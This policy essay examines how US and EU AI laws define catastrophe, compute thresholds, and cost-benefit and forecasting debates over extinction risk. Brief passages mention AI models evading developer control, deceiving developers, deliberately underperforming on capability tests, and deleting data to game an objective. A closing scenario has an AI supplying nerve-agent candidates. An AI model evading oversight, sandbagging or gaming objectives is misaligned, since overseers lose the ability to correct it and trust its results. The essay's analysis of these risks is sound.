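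### How Congress defined a faked image

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online if four conditions hold:

- The person did not consent to its publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

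A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, AI or any other technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine one.

Prosecutors can check most of the definition against the image and a few facts about how it got online. The definition should also last, because it covers forgeries made with tools not yet invented. Congress borrowed the meaning of "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 law that lets people sue over the publication of intimate images.

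The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that neither the Act nor the statute it amends defines "knowingly" or "publish". Courts will also have to interpret the standards "reasonable person" and "public concern". The Act's definition excludes crude fakes that humiliate someone without fooling anybody. Advocates told The 19th (2025) that a viral fake video of Donald Trump licking Elon Musk's feet would not necessarily qualify either.

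A law against a concrete harm can also contain several standards, but it has the advantage that prosecutors will probably bring enough cases for courts to settle what the standards mean.

Concrete harms can also be hard to define. Cyberattacks happen every day, and they have known victims and mechanisms. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious ones. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

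### How AI laws define a catastrophe

Nobody can describe the first AI catastrophe the way Congress described a faked image, so most American drafters have defined catastrophe by a minimum amount of harm and a short list of ways that harm could happen.

California's vetoed SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, or in some cases at least $500 million of damage, from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The bill set no number for "mass casualties", and it included a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity.

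SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, is more precise. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

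- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

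Later American texts mostly copy this definition. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is almost identical, but it specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. (Without that exclusion, a bad afternoon on the stock market could arguably be a catastrophe.)

| Law or proposal | What it defines | Minimum harm | How the harm must arise |
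|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" or, in some cases, $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, crimes by a model, or anything comparably grave |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophic risk | As SB 53, without lost share value | As SB 53 |
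| AI Act, EU | Systemic risk | No number | Any large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models |
| FRONTIER Act, federal bill | Catastrophic risk | As SB 53, without lost share value | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
| AEGIS Act, Anthropic's draft | Imminent enumerated risk | Same numbers as SB 53 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Sanders and Casar, planned bill | Artificial superintelligence | None | Not applicable: the bill would ban the system itself |

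SB 53 sets a fixed rule for the size of a harm, but its likelihood is left to a standard that requires judgment. An official could count the dead after a disaster and determine whether there were more than 50, but a developer has to decide beforehand whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", and the statute gives no probability. A one in ten chance of 60 deaths presumably qualifies and a one in a trillion chance presumably does not, but developers have to use their own judgment about everything in between.

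The threshold of 50 deaths also seems somewhat arbitrary. In July 2025, the bill set it at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and the enacted version does not explain why 50 is better. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed threshold is still useful, just as drivers benefit from knowing the speed limit.

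The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition could include gradual harms that no American definition covers, but a company can't easily tell which risks fall outside it.

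A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, narrows the definition somewhat by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The first three named risks overlap heavily with California's list. Manipulation is not on that list and would be hard to fit into a definition that depends on counting injuries.

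Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban a type of system, so they don't need to predict how it would cause harm. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a summary of their planned bill defines artificial superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. It is unclear which humans and which tasks they mean. AI models already outperform most people on many tests but still do badly at some things people find easy. A developer might not know that a system was illegal until it had finished training it. Nobody could safely test whether a system could dominate humanity.

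### Harms that fall outside the definitions

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it count only harm from a single incident. If a model helped criminals commit 1,000 separate frauds, each costing the victims $2 million, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each fraud would be far below it. The laws would also exclude the harm in Kolt's example of AI tools that spread bugs through other people's software, for the same reason, however large the total damage.

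Drafters can define catastrophic harm without requiring that it come from a single incident. SB 1047 would have counted damage from a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, did not include the words "single incident". They added the requirement in the FRONTIER Act. There is a reasonable case for it, because over enough years almost any popular product, even a ladder, contributes to 50 serious injuries, and a definition that covered all of them would be too broad to be useful.

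Smaller accidents also matter because they could warn regulators about larger ones. Definitions of a reportable "critical safety incident" differ more than definitions of catastrophe. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face physically injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

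The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, even one that caused no harm, which would give regulators much earlier warning. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could reasonably wonder whether the term includes an AI agent that ignores an instruction and deletes the wrong file.

### The argument about 50 people

The 50-person threshold became controversial in October 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model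 evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

The draft angered many of the people who usually want AI regulation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that other critics said it let technology companies dictate an acceptable body count.

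The threshold describes how bad the possible harm must be, and the government can act before anyone dies, so the complaint about body counts is partly a misunderstanding. California had also had the same number in law for a year. In SB 53, the number mainly determines which dangers a company's safety plan has to discuss, so a slightly wrong number makes the plan slightly too long or too short. But in the AEGIS draft, it limits the government's power to stop a model, so officials could not use that power even if they learned that a model was likely to kill 40 people.

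The word "imminent" may matter more than the number. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the work would take another year, a judge might well decide that the danger is foreseeable but not imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem in a milder form. The bill would let the government suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as one that is "present or impending". Since a risk is only a possibility of harm, almost any catastrophic risk from an existing model could be described as present.

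Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company wanted Commerce to be able to ask a court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment, to block a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That is arguably a better test than the one in the draft, because evaluators can examine capabilities and safeguards today but would have to predict an imminent mass casualty event. Cimino also said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced and took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill.

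Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more sympathetic. According to CNA, he called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A high threshold also stops officials from using a safety law against a company they dislike, which the critics tended to overlook. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June.

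### Computation and revenue as proxies

All these definitions describe a possible harm, so a company cannot tell from them whether the law applies to it. Most of the laws therefore use a measurable proxy for the risk, usually the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Developers can estimate this before training begins. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most language models, a good approximation is:

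operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks. Its developer must notify the European Commission but may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of, for example, its abilities or number of users. California's law uses a fixed cutoff of 10²⁶ operations, which includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training.

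SB 53 then adds a revenue threshold. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations has some basic duties, such as publishing a report on each new model, but only those whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million have to write and follow a safety framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York's bill covered models that cost over $100 million in computation, until legislators adopted California's thresholds.

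Revenue is a poor measure of danger. It mostly measures whether a company can afford to comply, so a revenue threshold can exempt the wrong companies. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet for sale could train an extremely capable model without reaching California's revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act also includes a test for spending on AI development, but its category of "large" developers requires at least $1 billion of spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, so the start-up would still escape the heavier duties. Anthropic's policy framework, as summarized in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would cover the start-up, because a developer needs to exceed only one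 of the two thresholds.

There is still a good practical case for proxies. California requires a state department to review its thresholds every year, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation does well on all of these. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that computation is easier to observe than a model's capabilities and is correlated with them. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use computation as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Mistakes in this modest role do fairly little harm, because a developer whose harmless model is caught only has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

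The more serious mistake is to miss a dangerous model. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, for fixed thresholds to work well. Leicht gives an example in *A Moving Target*. Developers found that they could improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, but a threshold on training computation does not count the extra computation this takes. Leicht thinks that within a year it would have been hard to classify the leading models using SB 1047's thresholds.

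The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, wants Congress to focus on abilities that create new kinds of threat, such as helping untrained people make biological weapons. He concedes that people will disagree about which threats count as new. Leicht is doubtful about laws that take effect when a model passes some test. A vague test would leave companies unsure whether the law applies to them, but they could train for a specific one or have their models deliberately underperform on it. The amount of computation may be a poor measure of danger, but it is much harder to fake in this way.

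### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then the time until a given ability needs only a tenth as much computation is:

t = log 10 / log g

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, which is California's threshold, would then take 10²⁵. If the yearly factor is six, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

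The lower rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. The paper found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so six is a little above the top of the range. Later work by Ho and others at Epoch, using a wider set of tests, produced higher estimates, so a factor of six is fast but not absurd.

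Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a model to learn to attack a power grid might fall faster or more slowly than their figures suggest. The average also hides sudden jumps. The most capable models at any given time will probably still be those built with the most computation, so a fixed threshold can continue to cover them while missing newer models that match older abilities with less computation. Whether this is acceptable depends on the danger. A model that can help make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous two years later, even if better models exist, unless defences have improved.

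A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as companies spend more on training. Models well behind the frontier cross 10²⁶ operations, and their developers take on duties that legislators meant for a handful of firms. A good law would therefore let someone raise or lower the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation. California's yearly review only produces recommendations, which the legislature may ignore. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described by Biometric Update, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

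The FRONTIER Act would create a new under secretary of commerce, who would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would consider improvements in efficiency but could only raise the thresholds. If efficiency tripled each year, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations at one review would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ at the next, two years later. The official could see that dangerous models were falling below a threshold but could not lower it.

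California's legislators seem to have expected this problem. They wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

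## Weighing costs against a harm nobody can price

Even a clearly worded rule may cost more than it is worth. Since 1981, US presidents have required most federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules. Legislatures can skip this step, but the companies that would pay usually make sure legislators hear about the costs. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes the standard test: a regulation's benefits must exceed its costs. Applying this test means putting a value on the harm the rule would prevent, including harm that may never happen.

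### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that a harm happens in a given year without the rule, L the loss if it happens, and e the share of the risk that the rule removes. The expected benefit of the rule is then p × e × L a year. If the rule costs C a year, it is worth having when p × e × L is greater than C. Dividing by e × L gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (e × L)

A regulator who cannot estimate the probability of a harm (p) can still work out the probability at which a rule's expected benefits would equal its costs (p*), and ask whether p is likely to be higher. US homeland security officials have done this for counterterrorism rules, because they can estimate what a security measure costs but not how often terrorists will attack.

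A hypothetical rule against AI-assisted fraud would cost $100 million a year and prevent 10% of the fraud. Investigators know to within 20% that the fraud costs victims $2 billion a year. The fraud is already happening, so p, the probability of the harm, is 1. The rule would save victims between $160 million and $240 million a year, which is more than it costs even at the low end.

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk of an AI catastrophe that would cause a loss of $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe without it is $1 billion / (0.1 × $1 trillion), or 1% a year.

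| Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected benefit per year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | −$990 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | −$900 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $10 billion | +$9 billion |

Two people could both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about the rule. Someone who believes the top row would call it a waste of money, and someone who believes the bottom row would call it a bargain.

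Real fraud losses are less certain than those in the invented example. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its panel expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But those forecasts differ by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 1,000 for the probabilities in the table. The fraud rule would pass unless losses were less than half of investigators' estimate.

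The weak point of the fraud calculation is e, the share of fraud the rule prevents. If the rule prevented only 4% of the fraud, it would save $80 million, which is less than it costs, even if the losses had been measured perfectly. Officials can check e by comparing fraud before and after the rule, or in places with and without it. They can't do that for a catastrophe. If the catastrophe rule removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even probability would rise from 1% to 10% a year.

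### The argument against using the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them.

In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability estimate needs evidence to support it. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They argue that a government needs evidence even more, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, if a government restricted the open release of AI models, it would owe an explanation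 to the people and companies who lost some of the benefits of open models.

A forecaster can explain an estimate by pointing to similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. Political forecasters have to use looser comparisons. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so before, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from other international agreements. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone estimate how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

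A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases, as it does when astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters have assumed that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

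That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which took place from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar, writing with the organisers, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. They forecast alone at first and then debated in groups, with incentives for accuracy and for persuading each other. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on it. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would make them converge. On most of the risks, they didn't. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction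 by 2100 were:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The 75th-percentile expert's estimate is at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity while cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

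Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for a forecaster's inability to explain her estimate of a very small risk, because no track record could identify people who exaggerate such risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities lie evenly between 0 and 1, her habit changes only one forecast in 100, and even then it barely reduces her measured accuracy.

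If her minimum is ε, the average gap between their scores is of order ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, two common ways to grade forecasts. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is roughly 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε at 1%, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the first and about a trillion under the second.

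The logarithmic scoring rule rewards some exaggeration, since a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect other upward biases. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, despite the money on offer.

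Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about officials using these numbers in cost-benefit calculations. If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any rule. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is to exist.

The break-even formula helps explain how this happens. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. If that is the loss, the $1 billion rule breaks even at an annual risk of about 3 in a million. The superforecasters' median, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 49 in a million a year, and the AI experts' is about 390. The rule passes easily on either estimate, so the disagreement between the two groups doesn't affect the result. But this assumes the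 rule removes a tenth of the risk. If it removed one part in 10,000, the break-even risk would be 0.3% a year, and the rule would fail on both estimates. The share of the risk removed is a second unknown, which Pascal's wager also has, and advocates of a rule rarely try to estimate it.

### Newer estimates

The tournament's figures are now four years old, and later ones are mostly higher. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Answers still vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*,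 Hanania gives the 25th percentile as 1% and the 75th as 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that different wordings had produced similar answers, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question had finished the survey. That completion rate shows that few people dropped out partway, but it doesn't account for those who never started. In the latest round, AI Impacts sent almost 20,000 invitations and got 2,052 responses.

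The same survey gives a good reason for caution. Respondents' median date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for when all occupations could be automated was 2098. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain a 56-year gap.

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He then said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

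The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about serious accidents. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

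This agreement doesn't settle whether a rule is worthwhile. An accident that killed 50 people would count as a loss of about $500 million, which is less than one year's cost of the catastrophe rule. The panel's 62% covers both that accident and disasters thousands of times worse, and the value of a rule depends mostly on how likely the worst ones are.

An estimate described in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* has the same difficulty. In a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years, defined as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 10% without further safeguards. If the danger is constant, a chance P over T years corresponds to 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) a year, so their estimate comes to about 2.1% a year. For a loss of $100 billion, the invented catastrophe rule needs a chance of 10% a year to break even, so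 it fails. For a million deaths, worth $10 trillion at $10 million each, it needs only 0.1% a year, so it passes, because the experts' estimate is about twenty times that.

The MIT question does have the advantage of specifying that no further safeguards are added, which most forecasts of AI catastrophe leave open. The formula requires the chance of harm without the rule, but forecasters usually predict what they think will happen, including what governments will do about it. Some of the institute's panellists gave low estimates because they thought smaller disasters would lead governments to intervene before anything killed 10% of humanity. A regulator who took those estimates as a reason to do nothing would undermine the assumption behind them.

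Forecasters could estimate the benefit of an AI bill by comparing the risk under present law with the risk under the bill, though the result would still be a guess. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought the lack of a baseline was fatal to such estimates. Analysts can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them, but AI companies already try to make their models controllable in order to sell them. The objection probably goes too far, because present law can serve as the baseline.

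### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A few weeks after the essay came out, Tokson (2024) replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that uncertainty alone should not prevent AI regulation. He thinks a ban on acting on beliefs that reasonable people can reject would invalidate a huge part of existing law. Governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities, though he concedes AI is more uncertain than any of these. He accepts that regulation might be wrong for other reasons, for example if officials judged that it would sacrifice larger benefits.

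This seems to describe accurately what governments do. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to protect the ozone layer in 1977, when manufacturers could still reasonably dispute the science. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, through policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Many policies could meet that test.

Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: the chance that someone builds AI more capable than people, the chance that it pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and the chance that this leads to extinction. Each has some precedent. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system trained to sort data quickly deleted it all because that was the fastest way. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier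 rate.

Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown in a similar way, but they have records of how often valves stick. For AI, the errors multiply along with the estimates. Someone who gives the three parts 80%, 70% and 40% gets 22%, while someone who gives them 20%, 20% and 2% gets 0.08%. Neither set of estimates is obviously unreasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of 280. Breaking the problem up does at least show the two people where they disagree, which in this case is mainly over the last part.

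Tokson wrote that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, this was true for only one version of the question. It has since become a better description, because Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in the December 2024 round gave at least 10%. (These were published researchers, and few of them have studied the risk in any depth.)

Forecasters make a different defence, which is that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is making a forecast, and that a number is easier to argue with than a word like "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As another reader of their essay pointed out, that is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so only those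 people have to justify their estimates. This is a reasonable principle for most laws, but it is hard to defend if the danger is large and irreversible, because the people a catastrophe would kill also have a claim to protection.

Forecasters also argue that changes in an estimate are informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still confident it would not happen. But forecasters had many past invasions to draw on, and everyone found out within weeks who was right. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute that ran the 2022 tournament brought together 22 concerned and sceptical participants to argue about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the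 disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Those differences will be slow to resolve.

A few hundred questions about rare events can be enough to raise serious doubts about a forecaster who exaggerates their probability. The argument that nobody can detect such exaggeration relies on tests that mix a few rare events with a great many ordinary ones, which is why they need an enormous number of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. She expects about three of them to happen, but almost certainly none will. If her forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. However, an AI catastrophe may be nothing like the events on which anyone could test her.

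Some people avoid probabilities by asking experts whether a risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. In effect, the experts were comparing p with p*. An official might find their answer useful but would have trouble defending it to someone who disagreed, because it doesn't include either number.

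### Deciding without probabilities

When a regulator cannot estimate probabilities, Arbel and colleagues recommend maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They argue that the benefits of AI are as uncertain as its dangers, so a sceptic cannot dismiss the dangers as speculative and still rely on the benefits. They also think that humanity can do without large gains, since human life is already valuable and people will keep inventing things without superhuman AI. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited people who care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, which might not describe how a patient with an incurable disease feels about medical AI.

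Maximin also gives an awkward answer for the catastrophe rule:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | No loss | $1 trillion |
| Rule | $1 billion | $1.001 trillion |

Someone who strictly follows maximin, choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would reject a rule that makes a catastrophe less likely but still possible. The worst case with the rule is a catastrophe plus the cost of the rule, which is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it does not justify regulation merely for reducing a meaningful catastrophic risk, although Tokson writes that it does. It supports rules that remove the worst case or make it less severe. A ban on dangerous systems might do that, if it worked, but most AI laws so far, which require safety plans and incident reports from companies, would not.

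Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm, even without proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this would forbid every option, because there are usually risks on all sides. A government that stops nuclear power to prevent accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. He suggested replacing the strong form with a more flexible "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where a harm might be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Even then, he would consider the cost of precautions and the new risks they create.

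Restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted could both lead to catastrophe. An advanced model might help someone start a pandemic, or help doctors stop one. Restrictions in one country might also let a less careful one take the lead. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid. They admit that this might leave too little time to develop what was needed, but they don't think a small gain in preparedness justifies leaving every other risk unregulated. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Testing models for a few weeks before release would hardly delay a vaccine, but a ban lasting decades might.

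In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens to cost-benefit analysis when losses have no obvious upper limit. He argued that when analysts have little data about extreme outcomes, the probability of a loss may fall more slowly than the loss grows. The expected loss then has no limit, and neither does the amount that society should pay to avoid it. This result is known as the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, analysts have to decide how bad things could get, and their conclusions may depend heavily on that choice.

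In a simple example with invented numbers, an AI accident costs at least $1 billion, and the chance of its costing at least a given amount halves each time that amount quadruples. If analysts count every loss above $1 trillion as exactly $1 trillion, the average accident costs about $62 billion. Raising the limit to $1 quadrillion increases the average to about $2 trillion and cuts any rule's break-even probability by a factor of about 32, without any new evidence about AI.

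William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, among them that people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid an extremely small chance of extinction, which they don't do. Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything on climate change either. He noted that the same mathematics might apply to other dangers, including "runaway computer systems", and society cannot spend without limit on each of them. His result is more useful as a warning that an average can hide the outcomes that matter most than as a way to choose a rule.

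### Pricing imagined disasters

Carpenter and colleagues think that better numbers are possible. The American exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta is their starting point. Their method for AI has two groups of people:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about a disaster, with a sequence of events, the people and AI systems involved, and a point at which someone could have stopped it.
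2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such a disaster would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The agency adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, along with anything learned from real events, and publishes it.
4. It writes another story and repeats the process.

In one scenario, a terrorist asks an AI model for toxic molecules that are cheap to make, produces five vials of nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through New York subway cars during the morning rush. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down.

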